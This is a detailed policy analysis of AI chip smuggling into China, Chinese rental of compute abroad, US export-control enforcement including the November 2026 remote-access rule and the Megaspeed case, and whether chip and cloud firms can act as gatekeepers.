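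| ChinaTalk | To end of 2025 | 452,000 H100 equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million | 25% of compute inside China |
| Epoch AI | To end of 2025 | 660,000 H100 equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million | About a third of compute inside China |

ChinaTalk calculates the share from its figures for the other sources of Chinese compute. If the top of Epoch AI's range is correct, most of the AI compute in China is smuggled.

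The three estimates agree partly because they share assumptions. ChinaTalk starts from CNAS's number, and Epoch AI borrowed CNAS's figures for how many sellers there are and how much they sell. Epoch AI's list of cases is more independent, but two cases account for 89 per cent of the compute on it, and both were still allegations when Epoch AI compiled the list. One is the Supermicro case, and the other concerns Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. Nvidia found only about 86,000 of them at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of the missing chips went to China.

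Customs records are a better check because they don't depend on anyone catching a smuggler. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. At the prices in the Supermicro case, the gap of about $3 billion would buy about 170,000 H100 equivalents. Some of those servers may have held ordinary processors, and trade statistics often disagree for reasons other than smuggling. Still, this gap covers only the route through Malaysia, and it makes a total in the hundreds of thousands easier to believe.

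Very little of the computing power that escapes through smuggling and offshore rental shows up in documents that name the chips. The research group C4ADS (2026) counted only explicit records and found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought 56 restricted chips over about six months. It also found 50 diverted shipments worth $13.4 million between 2023 and 2025. C4ADS says these figures almost certainly understate the problem.

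Epoch AI estimates that smuggled computing power grew from about 159,000 H100 equivalents in 2024 to 480,000 in 2025. The number of chips rose much less, from 169,000 to 280,000, because smugglers switched to Nvidia's faster Blackwell generation. US policy also increased demand. Between April and July 2025, the US government blocked sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China, and the Financial Times reported that smugglers brought in more than $1 billion of AI chips in those months. Epoch AI does not know whether the flow has since grown or shrunk.

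A stock of 660,000 H100 equivalents would be enough for about seventeen simultaneous training runs of 10^26 FLOP, if each used 39,000 of them for 90 days, but the chips are not all in one place. Many sellers deal in dozens or hundreds at a time, and one of the larger reported orders was for 2,400 H100s. At a third of full speed, those chips would take nearly five months to reach 10^25 FLOP, the EU's threshold. ChinaTalk also notes that Nvidia won't service smuggled chips, which makes large clusters harder to keep running. The total is therefore a better measure of China's overall computing power than of how many frontier training runs someone could hide there. The large alleged diversions are the exception, because any one of them could have supplied thousands of chips to a single buyer.

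### The main prosecutions

On 8 December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that its Operation Gatekeeper had broken up a chip-smuggling network. An American, Alan Hao Hsu, and his Texas company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty to smuggling H100 and H200 chips worth at least $160 million, according to Arnold & Porter's *DOJ Announces Shutdown Of Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* (2025). The authorities also arrested two other businessmen, charging Benlin Yuan with conspiring to break export-control law and Fanyue Gong with conspiring to smuggle goods. On the same day President Trump said that the United States would let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved customers in China, so one of the two chip models in the case might soon have been legal to sell there.

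The Supermicro case is much larger. Prosecutors accuse several employees of diverting $2.5 billion of servers to a company that was passing them on to China. The indictment gives a dollar figure for servers reaching China only for April and May 2025 ($510 million), but prosecutors also allege that most of the company's orders went there. Singapore charged three men with fraud over $390 million of servers.

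In a joint statement on 16 November 2026, the Commerce and Justice departments counted 17 defendants in six chip-smuggling investigations, according to Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026). The departments announced no charges against Megaspeed.

It is hard to tell from these cases how much smuggling the authorities are stopping. Based on Hsu's plea agreement, Epoch AI counted only 1,776 chips as having reached China, less than 0.3 per cent of its estimate of the total. The Supermicro servers, if they all arrived, would make up about a fifth of that total. BIS also points to its penalties, which rose from about $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025. Mondaq's *BIS FY2025 Annual Report Signals Major Increase In Export Enforcement* shows that $95 million of the 2025 penalties came from one case about chip-design software.

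### Chips that Chinese companies rent abroad

Since October 2023, US rules have barred exports of advanced chips to third countries if the chips are "for an entity" with headquarters in China. National Law Review explains that the rule did not expressly cover renting out computing time. In 2025 BIS said it would not enforce restrictions that would have limited these rentals. The industry treated the rentals as legal until November 2026, when BIS introduced a licence requirement for the larger ones.

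ChinaTalk has published the most detailed estimate of how much compute Chinese companies rent, as part of a count of everything they can use:

| Source of compute | H100 equivalents (median) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Bought legally from foreign firms | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Made by Chinese chip companies | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
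| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

For the last source, ChinaTalk assigned a range to each known overseas cluster, mostly in South-East Asia, and applied a multiplier for those it had missed. The largest uncertainty is over a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that Oracle runs for ByteDance. A second ChinaTalk article estimated the total from the compute that Chinese models seem to need and reached nearly the same figure. This supports the total of 2.8 million but doesn't confirm that a million of it is rented.

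The four big American cloud companies could resolve much of this uncertainty, but none would tell ChinaTalk how much of their compute serves Chinese customers. Without those figures, the essay *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* could only place the amount between 670,000 and about 9 million H100 equivalents. The upper bound is based on all the compute American clouds have left after serving their American AI customers, so it is probably far too high.

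Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand are regularly among the ten biggest importers of AI chips. Malaysia alone has attracted nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*. Epoch AI lists no user for the large sites at Nusajaya in Malaysia and Batam in Indonesia, which are part of this boom.

Import figures don't show whether computers will be rented out or smuggled onward. Taiwan exported $1.87 billion of computer systems to Malaysia in March 2025, more than four times as much as a year earlier, and Tom's Hardware could not say whether the machines would stay there. Some may also have gone to a third kind of buyer, the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. When the Commerce Department dropped the Biden administration's last export framework in May 2025, it left unclear whether these subsidiaries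 needed a licence to buy chips. The think tank FDD (2026) notes that orders to South-East Asia surged over the following year, but nobody knows how many chips the subsidiaries bought.

ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent are the best-known Chinese customers of overseas data centres. Senator Maria Cantwell has cited reporting that ByteDance and Alibaba trained models on advanced Nvidia chips in such centres, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*. Smaller companies also use computing power abroad. Fortune (2025) relays a Wall Street Journal report that Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia in March 2025 to build AI models on Nvidia servers there, and planned to take the models home.

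Chinese companies seem able to use their rented compute for large training runs, although ChinaTalk doubts this because of the delay on the connection to China. The chips in a training run mainly need fast connections to one another, which they have in a single data centre wherever the customer is. The delay does more harm when a model has to answer users in China. 24 Chasa's *Американци отмениха сделка за 7 млрд. долара с китайска фирма* also recounts a Financial Times finding that Chinese companies use foreign data centres especially for training, where Chinese chips still have limitations. A better reason for caution is that the million H100 equivalents are spread over many sites, so no customer can use them all for one run.

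### Oracle's cancelled deal with Tencent

On 30 September 2026 the Financial Times reported that Tencent had agreed to lease about 100,000 advanced AI chips from Oracle for five years. The Straits Times' *China’s Tencent leases 100,000 chips from US tech firm Oracle* (2026) puts the deal's estimated value at $7 billion, with about 30 per cent payable upfront. The chips were in several Oracle data centres in South-East Asia. Tencent planned to use them first to train larger versions of its Hunyuan models, according to Exame's *Tencent aluga acesso a 100 mil chips da Oracle fora da China* (2026).

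The reports don't name the chip model. If the chips were Blackwells, each with the computing power of about 2.5 H100s, the contract would have given Tencent 250,000 H100 equivalents, more than a third of the computing power that Epoch AI estimates smugglers had brought into China by the end of 2025. Tencent would have bought it legally from an American company, under the rules as the industry then understood them.

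Five weeks later the Financial Times reported that Oracle had cancelled the contract after US officials raised concerns. Officials from Guangdong, Tencent's home province, had meanwhile urged the company to support Chinese chips, according to Reuters' *Oracle abandons $7 billion Tencent AI deal under Trump's pressure* (2026). Reuters could not verify either report, and neither company has commented.

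### What remains visible

When a chip is smuggled, Nvidia and the server maker know only about the buyer who passed it on. Whoever runs the chip in China is under the Chinese government's jurisdiction, and Chinese law doesn't forbid reselling chips subject to US export controls.

A rented chip, in contrast, still appears in an operator's billing and usage records. But that operator may be regulated by a government, such as Malaysia's or Singapore's, that has never asked for those records.

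Sometimes the records are also divided among several companies. The New York Times reported that Speedmatrix, a Malaysian subsidiary of Megaspeed, operated Nvidia chips for Alibaba in a Johor data centre owned by the Malaysian company YTL. YTL says that it only provides space, power, cooling and connectivity, and it called reports that it had helped transfer chips to Chinese customers "completely untrue", according to The Business Times' *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (2026). A landlord in this position may not know who uses the machines in its building, so an inspector would have to ask the tenant.

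The Oracle case shows how much influence Washington has when the operator is American, since it apparently needed only to express concern. The cancellation helped keep computing power from a rival state, but it may also have lost the United States a source of information about dangerous training runs, because Oracle could have kept records of what Tencent did with 100,000 chips. If Tencent now trains its models on Huawei chips in Guangdong, no American company will have any records of that training.

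### What host countries do

In March 2025 Malaysia promised to track AI chips, and its trade minister told the Financial Times that Washington wanted it to monitor every Nvidia shipment. Since July 2025, companies have needed a permit to export high-performance American AI chips from Malaysia or move them through the country. On 12 November 2026 the current trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said that a law would require data centres to disclose their electricity use and the number of AI chips they import.

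That duty is not yet in force. The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026) reports that the government expects to bring a data-centre bill to Parliament in 2027 and that the disclosure duty will cover only chips under US export controls. Johari's ministry also had no details yet about the operators' Chinese customers. The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs* reports that Johari told Parliament on 1 December, "We do not even know who is importing these chips," and that he asked the United States for a list of buyers. Less than three weeks earlier, he had said that the US authorities could always check with his government if they needed confirmation about re-exports.

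The planned disclosures would help uncover smuggling. If a company imported 10,000 chips but its data centre used hardly any electricity, an official would have good reason to visit. However, power use alone is a poor way to count chips. The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026) notes that Johari did not say whether operators would have to give serial numbers or accept inspections. An import count also would not show who rents the chips.

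It isn't clear that Malaysia wants to stop the renting. Its permits cover chips that leave the country, and Johari said he could not see what law would apply if Speedmatrix bought chips for its own use in data centres, according to *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026). The government started checking whether Speedmatrix had re-exported any chips. After Washington blacklisted the company, the government also prepared to advise data-centre operators not to do business with Speedmatrix. But a country with nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment has little reason to look for Chinese tenants on its own initiative.

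Singapore has relied on its laws against fraud and false declarations. It charged the three men in the $390 million case, and The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* reports that Singapore also investigated whether Megaspeed had declared Malaysia as the destination for servers that later went elsewhere. Singaporean police joined BIS agents on a visit to the company in June 2025. These laws help against smuggling, but a Chinese company that openly rents computing time makes no false declaration.

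### How few inspectors there are

BIS has very few people abroad to check any of this. Its head, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress in June 2025 that it had 12 export control officers overseas and wanted 30, according to Axios (2025). By April 2026, BIS reported having 25 and asked for more than 65 in its budget request, according to Mondaq's *More Guards, No Guides*. The Atlantic still counted only about a dozen BIS agents overseas in November, out of fewer than 200, according to RedState's *New Revelations About Lutnick's Security Detail Put Commerce's Priorities Under Scrutiny* (2026). The figure of 25 may include unfilled posts.

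These officers check every kind of controlled American export, from machine parts to software. In the 2025 financial year BIS completed 1,840 checks on foreign buyers in 73 countries. Its overseas officers did 88 per cent of them, an average of 65 to 135 each, depending on which staff count is right. According to a bill described in Export Compliance Daily's *House Bill Would Add Export Control Officers at BIS* (2025), one officer often covers several countries, and dozens of countries have none.

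Kessler said in July 2026 that his investigators had more cases and leads than they could handle. Former officials told CBS that up to 50 skilled employees had left within 18 months. The Atlantic reported that three or four BIS agents at a time had been guarding Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The department described this as a temporary response to threats against him. On 20 November the department's inspector general opened an evaluation of how BIS oversees advanced chips.

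BIS has $235 million for 2026 and has asked for $450 million for 2027, including funds for 290 more agents, according to Mondaq's *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)* (2026). But the smugglers can afford to keep up. CNAS calculated that three reported cases had probably earned them $140 million, more than double what BIS then spent on export enforcement in a year.

Large data centres would be easier to inspect. Malaysia had 55 in operation in November 2026, and an inspector who visited one a week could visit them all in just over a year, if the Malaysian government agreed. The inspector could count the chips and compare the totals with Nvidia's sales records. Finding out who was renting the chips would require the operators' customer records, which most Malaysian operators have promised their clients they will keep confidential.

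## Do chip firms and cloud providers make reliable gatekeepers?

BIS has too few officers to visit every data centre that holds American chips, so it increasingly makes companies check one another. A gatekeeper is a private firm that the law requires to check customers, keep records, file reports or refuse service on a regulator's behalf. Chip firms and cloud operators can do this work if the facts are in their own records and they would lose more by ignoring a problem than by refusing a sale. They are much less reliable if nobody asks for their files. Nvidia, for example, put the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed on its "no sell" list only after US investigators asked for its sales records.

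### How banks check their customers

Banks have served as gatekeepers for decades. Money launderers usually need a bank, and banks, unlike the police, see their customers' payments every day. The US Bank Secrecy Act therefore requires banks to look for laundering and report it. FinCEN, the Treasury office that enforces the Act, lists the main duties in its *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2026), issued to Bank of America. A bank must write down its controls, put someone in charge of them, train its staff and arrange independent tests of the system. It must also understand what each customer wants an account for, so it can recognise payments that don't fit, such as weekly transfers from a shipping company to a florist.

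If the customer is a company, the bank must identify everyone who owns at least 25 per cent of it, plus one person who runs it, according to Holland & Knight's *FinCEN Proposes Changes To Customer Due Diligence Requirements For Financial Institutions* (2026). The bank would therefore not have to identify any of five owners with 20 per cent each, unless one of them also ran the company. The bank must verify the identities of the people named. But it may rely on what the company tells it about their ownership unless it has reason to doubt it, according to National Law Review's *FinCEN's Proposed CDD Rule* (2026).

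The closest parallel to the chip trade is the correspondent account, which an American bank holds for a foreign bank. The foreign bank's customers, whom the American bank has never met, send money through this account. The law requires the American bank to assess the foreign bank's risk and monitor the account for signs of money laundering. A chip firm that sells to a data centre in Malaysia has much the same problem, because it knows the data centre but not the companies that rent the machines.

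The duties don't always work. Bank of America admitted violations and agreed to pay a penalty in October 2026. Legal 500's *AML Compliance Failures* (2026) describes another case, from August, in which FinCEN fined UBS Financial Services $125 million for wilful violations and made it re-examine past transactions. The article also lists typical failures, such as collecting identity documents without understanding the customer, installing monitoring software that never receives the relevant transactions, and generating alerts that nobody reviews in time. A cloud operator could easily make the same mistakes, for instance by monitoring the machines it manages but not the bare machines it rents out.

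Penalties are poor evidence of how much laundering the duties stop, because they count only the failures that inspectors found, not the criminals who stayed away from banks or got through unnoticed. The two cases do show that large, experienced financial firms still neglect these duties even when they have known for years that an inspector may come. A three-year-old cloud company probably wouldn't do better.

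The paperwork is also a burden, which FinCEN has been trying to reduce. Until February 2026, banks generally had to identify a company's owners again each time it opened another account. FinCEN then let them identify the owners only once, unless they had reason to doubt the answers or thought the customer risky. In November it proposed writing this change into the regulation.

### What a gatekeeper needs

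A gatekeeper has to be able to detect the violations it is supposed to prevent. A cloud operator can enforce a limit on rentals using its billing records, but it can't tell from them whether a customer's model is dangerous. If a law told operators to refuse dangerous models, they would mostly be guessing.

The gatekeeper must also stand to lose by ignoring what it sees. Suppose a cloud operator would make $100 million in profit from a suspicious customer and has a one-in-ten chance of being caught. The fine would have to exceed $1 billion to make refusing the customer more profitable. The UBS fine was an eighth of that. Losing its chip supply would hurt a neocloud much more than most fines, because it has almost nowhere else to buy chips.

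If the penalties are severe, however, a gatekeeper may refuse too many customers. It gets little credit for accepting an honest customer who looks suspicious, and it could be punished heavily for accepting a dishonest one. A Malaysian data centre might then turn away every customer with a Chinese shareholder, including those the law allows it to serve. This would hurt the customers, who have no say in the decision.

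Finally, someone has to inspect the gatekeepers, or the penalties won't deter them. Inspection is the weakest point in the chip trade, because BIS has so few officers abroad. Google, Meta and xAI train models in their own data centres, so they would be their own gatekeepers.

### Two measures that never took hold

American rules have changed several times, and none of the earlier ones lasted long enough to show how well companies would act as gatekeepers. The 2023 executive order required developers of any nationality to report training runs above a set threshold, but its customer checks for cloud operators covered only foreigners. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

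In the same month, the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, buyers and countries that accepted certain safety and security measures would have got the chips more easily. Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. BIS announced that month that it would drop the rule, and formally rescinded it in November 2026 without ever enforcing it.

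### The H200 licences of January 2026

The next attempt came with a decision to sell more. Until January 2026, BIS normally refused licences to sell chips like Nvidia's H200 to China. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced this with case-by-case decisions, provided the seller meets a list of conditions. The main ones are:

- The chip's TPP must be below 21,000, and its memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second.
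- The total computing power of that chip model sent to China and Macau may not exceed half of what American customers have received.
- The buyer must describe its know-your-customer procedures for keeping out military users and others whom US law bars.
- The seller must list the expected remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other places, including foreign subsidiaries of companies based there.
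- A buyer that rents out the chips may not pass on models trained on them to anyone the licence application didn't name, unless BIS agrees.
- An independent American laboratory must test a sample from every shipment to confirm that the chips are what the seller claims.

The strictest check is on a chip's speed, which is also the easiest thing to verify. The laboratory can measure it on a test bench, and must have no financial stake in the seller or the buyer. For the buyer's customers, the seller only has to obtain a description of the procedures and a list of names, both supplied by the buyer or someone else in the deal. The condition on models is even harder to enforce, because Nvidia cannot know whether someone in China has copied a model's file. BIS says it will routinely confirm the relevant parts of these certifications, "using any methods it deems appropriate".

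BIS expected about 100 more licence applications a year and about 28 extra hours of form-filling in total. That estimate presumably leaves out the work of screening remote users, which the buyers would have to do.

The new policy also had an odd effect on Chinese companies with operations abroad. A company headquartered in Beijing could now hope for a licence to install H200s in China, but BIS would still presume against licensing the same company to install them in Malaysia. As the industry understood the rules, though, the company could rent chips there.

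### The remote-access rule, step by step

*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (BIS, 2026), a rule that took effect on 19 November, covers chip rental. BIS announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed the work and written the rule. The Treasury includes FinCEN, which may explain why parts of the rule resemble a bank's duties towards its foreign correspondent banks.

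Suppose a server maker wants to sell 1,000 Nvidia B300 chips to a data centre in Portugal that rents computing time to several companies.

1. The seller must find out whether the data centre serves, or will serve, companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau, Russia, Iran or any of the other countries under a US arms embargo.
2. If it does, the seller must add up the computing power that these companies can use. The limit is 12 million TPP. A B300 has a TPP of 54,000, so a Chinese-owned customer that rents 250 of them gets 13.5 million and takes the data centre over the limit.
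3. Above the limit, the seller needs a licence from BIS, which decides case by case.
4. To show that it had no reason to expect such customers, the seller must get information on the data centre's own customer checks and be able to give it to BIS. Those checks must cover direct and indirect ownership and control.
5. If the data centre won't or can't answer, the law presumes that the seller knew. The seller must resolve the doubt before it ships anything.

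Under the fifth step, a seller can be liable if a question goes unanswered, so it has a reason to press for an answer. Without this step, a seller would be safest asking no questions, since it couldn't be blamed for what it didn't know. The step doesn't help much against a data centre that gives a false answer with convincing documents.

The ownership check seems stricter than the one for banks. BIS asks about "direct or indirect ownership or control" in general, whereas banks must identify only owners with 25 per cent or more. According to National Law Review, BIS wants to stop companies from escaping the rule through restructurings and spin-offs. But a bank asks its own customers, while a server maker has to rely on what a data centre in another country found out about companies the server maker has never dealt with.

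Holland & Knight points out that the control also applies if the data centre's customer is, say, a British firm that trains models for a Chinese company or supplies models to one. The data centre's operator would then have to know who the customer's clients are as well as who owns the customer. Legal 500's *Why BIS's New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) adds that several customers may share the same machines, that work can move between connected sites, and that intermediaries may hide who ultimately gets the computing power.

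Data centre operators also have duties. If an operator buys chips for European customers and later rents more than the permitted amount to Chinese ones, BIS treats the change as a new transfer that needs a licence. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), this applies even to an operator that had no part in importing the chips, and foreign data centres run by American companies are not exempt. Operators that already served such customers above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or face restrictions on future exports.

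One exemption lets Chinese companies rent any amount of computing power for commercial recommender systems, which rank products or videos for users, if the seller reports the arrangement to BIS. The system must do nothing else and may not generate content. ByteDance and Alibaba could both use such an exemption. But an operator that sees only chip readings will find it hard to confirm that a job is just a recommender system, so it will depend largely on what the customer declares.

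The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever uses them. Companies with an American parent don't need a licence, but their suppliers must send BIS monthly reports on who received which chips, how many, and how powerful they were. These reports could become a partial register of AI chips at American-owned sites in the five countries, such as Oracle's in Batam, but they wouldn't show how tenants used the chips.

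BIS threatens governments that might tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter controls on chip exports. The threat gives Malaysia a reason to check for Chinese tenants, which it had little reason of its own to do before.

### What 758 chips can do

Twelve million TPP is a small amount of computing power, equivalent to 758 H100s, 334 B200s or 223 B300s, according to National Law Review. At about 1.5 kilowatts each, 758 H100s would draw a little over one megawatt, but in May 2025 BIS had advised exporters to look closely at data centres above ten megawatts. The AI Diffusion Rule would have let each customer buy 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, more than twice the new limit.

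To see what the limit means for training at 16-bit precision, divide 12 million TPP by 16. The result is 750,000 trillion operations a second, or 7.5 × 10^17. At 40 per cent utilisation the chips would perform 3 × 10^17, so the time they need to reach the EU's threshold is:

10^25 ÷ (3 × 10^17) ≈ 33 million seconds, or about 386 days

With 8-bit numbers throughout, the chips could reach that total in a little over six months. A run of 10^26 FLOP would take them more than ten years at 16 bits. The limit is therefore low enough to stop any single data centre from renting a Chinese company enough computing power to train a frontier model in a reasonable time. Tencent's cancelled contract with Oracle covered about 100,000 chips. Even if all of them had been H100s, the contract would have exceeded the limit by a factor of 130.

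A customer could try to stay within the limit by renting 700 H100s from each of ten operators. BIS partly anticipated this by applying the limit to linked data centres as well as single ones. Two sites count as linked if they share work and data as one system, even if they are connected only digitally. Under this definition, ten unrelated operators would not be linked merely because they had the same customer. The customer could run ten separate jobs, each within the limit, but would have trouble combining the chips for one large training run.

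The limit is much easier for a gatekeeper to apply than a threshold in FLOP, because the operator only has to count the chips it rents out and look up their TPP. It can do this before the work begins, without measuring utilisation or finding out whether the customer is training anything.

### Had the law covered rental all along?

BIS claims that some of the rentals had been illegal since 2023. It now interprets the older control on exports "for an entity" headquartered in China as covering chips in a third country if a Chinese company bought them or remotely used more than half of the data centre's computing power. It advises companies that broke the control under this interpretation to report themselves.

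The old and new tests catch different arrangements. An operator with 10,000 H100s that rented 4,000 of them to a Chinese company would pass the old 50 per cent test but be far above the new limit. An operator that rented its entire stock of 600 H100s to a Chinese company would be below the new limit but fail the old test.

The law firms are sceptical. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls BIS's statements about past deployments "significant but contestable". WilmerHale notes that BIS had advised that providing computing capacity fell outside the export regulations, because the provider doesn't send the user any goods, software or technology. BIS had also urged Congress to extend its powers to cloud computing through the Remote Access Security Act, but Congress has not passed it. WilmerHale thinks it is unclear whether BIS has the legal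 authority for everything in the new rule.

BIS has a reasonable case where a Chinese company paid for chips and had them installed in Malaysia, because someone exported those chips for that company. The 50 per cent test is much harder to derive from the words "for an entity". BIS's earlier advice also makes it difficult to blame operators who relied on it, though only a court could settle the matter.

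The dispute matters for gatekeeping because operators have to record who used their chips. If BIS can later declare that an accepted practice was always illegal, the companies with the most complete records will be the easiest to punish. An operator might reasonably keep only the records it must. A government that wants candid reports would do better to enforce a new duty only from the day it takes effect.

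### Nationality instead of danger

The remote-access rule applies to customers based on their nationality. It covers a Chinese-owned company that rents 800 H100s to study the weather. But if a British company rented 100,000 chips from an American operator in Johor and trained the largest model in the world, neither the chip seller nor the operator would have to tell BIS about the training run.

Like the Chip Security Act, the rule leaves out data centres in the United States, because chips that stay in the country have not been exported. According to National Law Review, the rule does not apply to computing power rented from an American site. Even a Chinese company could therefore rent chips in Texas without needing a licence under it.

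These omissions make sense given BIS's stated purpose for the rule, which is to keep computing power from a rival state. They are a weakness only if someone presents the rule as a substitute for safety regulation. A government that wanted to find dangerous training runs could use similar customer checks, but it would have to apply them to everyone above a certain size and start with domestic data centres.

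### Megaspeed

Megaspeed bought huge numbers of Nvidia chips and then came under suspicion of passing some of them to China. Nobody has charged the company. Most public information about the case comes from press investigations and a joint statement by the US Commerce and Justice departments, which Mint's *US began investigating Singaporean company Megaspeed in 2024* summarises. Shilov's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI* relays the New York Times's findings, and Reuters' *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* covers the latest events.

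| Date | Event | Source of the claim |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud company with state investors, creates the Singapore unit that becomes Megaspeed | New York Times |
| 2024 | Megaspeed commits to buying $2 billion of Nvidia chips within a year | New York Times |
| 2024 | The Commerce Department opens an investigation after noticing suspicious activity | US joint statement |
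| May 2025 | Commerce asks Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed | US joint statement |
| June 2025 | Nvidia puts Megaspeed on its "no sell" list | US joint statement |
| June 2025 | US and Singaporean officials visit Megaspeed and interview its chief executive | US joint statement |
| 23 November 2026 | Commerce puts Megaspeed on its trade blacklist | Reuters |
| 24 November 2026 | Singapore's prime minister says its own investigation continues | Reuters |

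Nvidia denied that Megaspeed had ties to China. Megaspeed says its business is lawful and complies with US export controls. Singapore investigated the company's former chief executive and released her because it found no basis for prosecution, according to Prime Minister Lawrence Wong. He said Singapore was examining whether the company had broken Singaporean law, which is a separate question from whether it broke US export rules.

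Nvidia counted about 50,000 fewer chips at the sites of its customer Megaspeed than Megaspeed had imported. The gap doesn't prove diversion, but a gatekeeper should notice such a discrepancy. Finding it required comparing sales with an on-site count, and a questionnaire about customer checks would not have revealed it.

Commerce had been investigating since 2024, but Nvidia cut Megaspeed off only in June 2025, a month after the request for records. Nvidia may have had no evidence before then, and the public record doesn't show what its staff knew. Still, the timing is consistent with Nvidia acting because the government was asking questions. The government was slow too. It took at least four months from opening the investigation to request records from the most obvious witness, and another 17 months after the site visit to blacklist Megaspeed.

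Megaspeed may have shipped chips to China, which would have broken export rules whose meaning nobody disputes. Or it may have kept the chips in Malaysia and rented them to Chinese companies, as reports about its subsidiary Speedmatrix and Alibaba suggest. That would have been illegal only if the 2023 control already covered rental. BIS itself had advised that computing services were outside the regulations, so Nvidia could hardly have refused such a customer on the ground that renting was illegal.

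The same order would meet more obstacles under the new rule. Sales to Singapore and Malaysia now require a licence if the buyer has no American parent, so BIS would have to approve the order before any chips left. If the New York Times is right about 7Road, the ownership check should turn up the Chinese connection. If Megaspeed declined to name its customers, Nvidia or the server maker would have to stop the sale or risk liability. Buyers could still lie, and a company can change its owners and customers after it receives the chips, but the government would no longer have to wait for a seller to suspect its own customer.

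### What Nvidia gains and loses by refusing

Nvidia earns money on every chip it sells, whoever ends up using it. It also invests in some neoclouds, so refusing to sell to one could lose Nvidia a sale and reduce the value of its investment. Reuters reported that Megaspeed was an Nvidia partner. This conflict of interest is a good reason not to rely on Nvidia alone for checks, though it doesn't mean that Nvidia ignored anything.

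Nvidia does have two reasons to be careful about whom it sells to. The first is that when chips are scarce, it can sell the chips from a refused order to the next customer in the queue, so refusing costs it little. If supply caught up with demand, refusing would cost more, and regulators should then expect Nvidia to be less willing to do it. The second is fear of the US government, because Nvidia needs licences for many of its foreign sales and would be hurt by a reputation for arming a rival state.

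The second motive seems stronger. Eleven days after the remote-access rule made sellers responsible for what their customers' customers did, Nvidia announced that foreign neoclouds would have to use its location software, which had been optional.

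## Should regulators want the chip and cloud markets to stay concentrated?

A regulator that monitors AI through its suppliers has a reason to dislike new suppliers, since each is another firm to find and inspect, while competition authorities usually want more suppliers. These goals conflict most when a government wants suppliers to refuse a customer, because the customer needs only one that agrees to serve it. They conflict much less over record-keeping, which can work with many suppliers as long as the government knows who they are and can make them report.

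### The case for accepting a few large suppliers

The best argument for accepting concentration is that much of it would exist anyway. Belfield (2023) writes in *Compute and Antitrust* that an advanced fab costs about $10 billion and takes several years to set up. A government that places duties on TSMC is therefore using a near-monopoly that it didn't create and couldn't quickly end.

A near-monopoly in chip manufacturing also needn't lead to one in AI. TSMC makes chips for Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD, and AI developers can compete fiercely while depending on the same fabs. Their rivalry may tempt them to cut corners on safety. TSMC has no frontier model to promote and gets paid whichever developer wins, so it is a better source of information than a competitor would be.

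The US government has left a monopoly in place under strict conditions before. *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition* (Corrigan, 2025), a paper for Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes the 1956 antitrust settlement that let AT&T keep its telephone business but required it to license more than 7,800 patents for free and stay out of other industries. Economists found that follow-on innovation outside telecommunications rose by 15 per cent. A similar settlement for compute would let a dominant supplier keep its position if it served everyone on equal terms and did not compete with its customers. TSMC already comes close to meeting these conditions, but Google, Microsoft and Amazon do not, because they compete with the developers they serve.

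High chip prices limit how many companies can afford a frontier training run, so some people might welcome them too. But they exclude developers with little money, who aren't necessarily the dangerous ones. Vipra and Myers West (2023) note in *Computational Power and AI*, a report for the AI Now Institute, that the largest model from a university had used only 1 per cent of the compute of the largest industry model. Expensive compute therefore also shuts out researchers who could check the developers' claims.

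### The competition case

Vipra and Myers West argue that dominant suppliers can charge more than a competitive market would allow, choose who gets scarce chips and tie customers to their other services. When they wrote, Microsoft was reportedly rationing access to its AI hardware. The neoclouds have since given customers more choice, though most of these companies still buy their chips from Nvidia.

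Suppliers also invest in the developers they serve. Corrigan recounts that in January 2023 Microsoft agreed to invest $10 billion in cash and cloud credits in OpenAI. In return, OpenAI made Microsoft its only cloud provider and promised it 75 per cent of profits until the investment was paid back, and 49 per cent after that. OpenAI is no longer exclusive to Microsoft and now also rents from Oracle and CoreWeave. But a deal like this is bad for monitoring as well as competition, because the supplier loses money if its report to a regulator delays the customer's next model.

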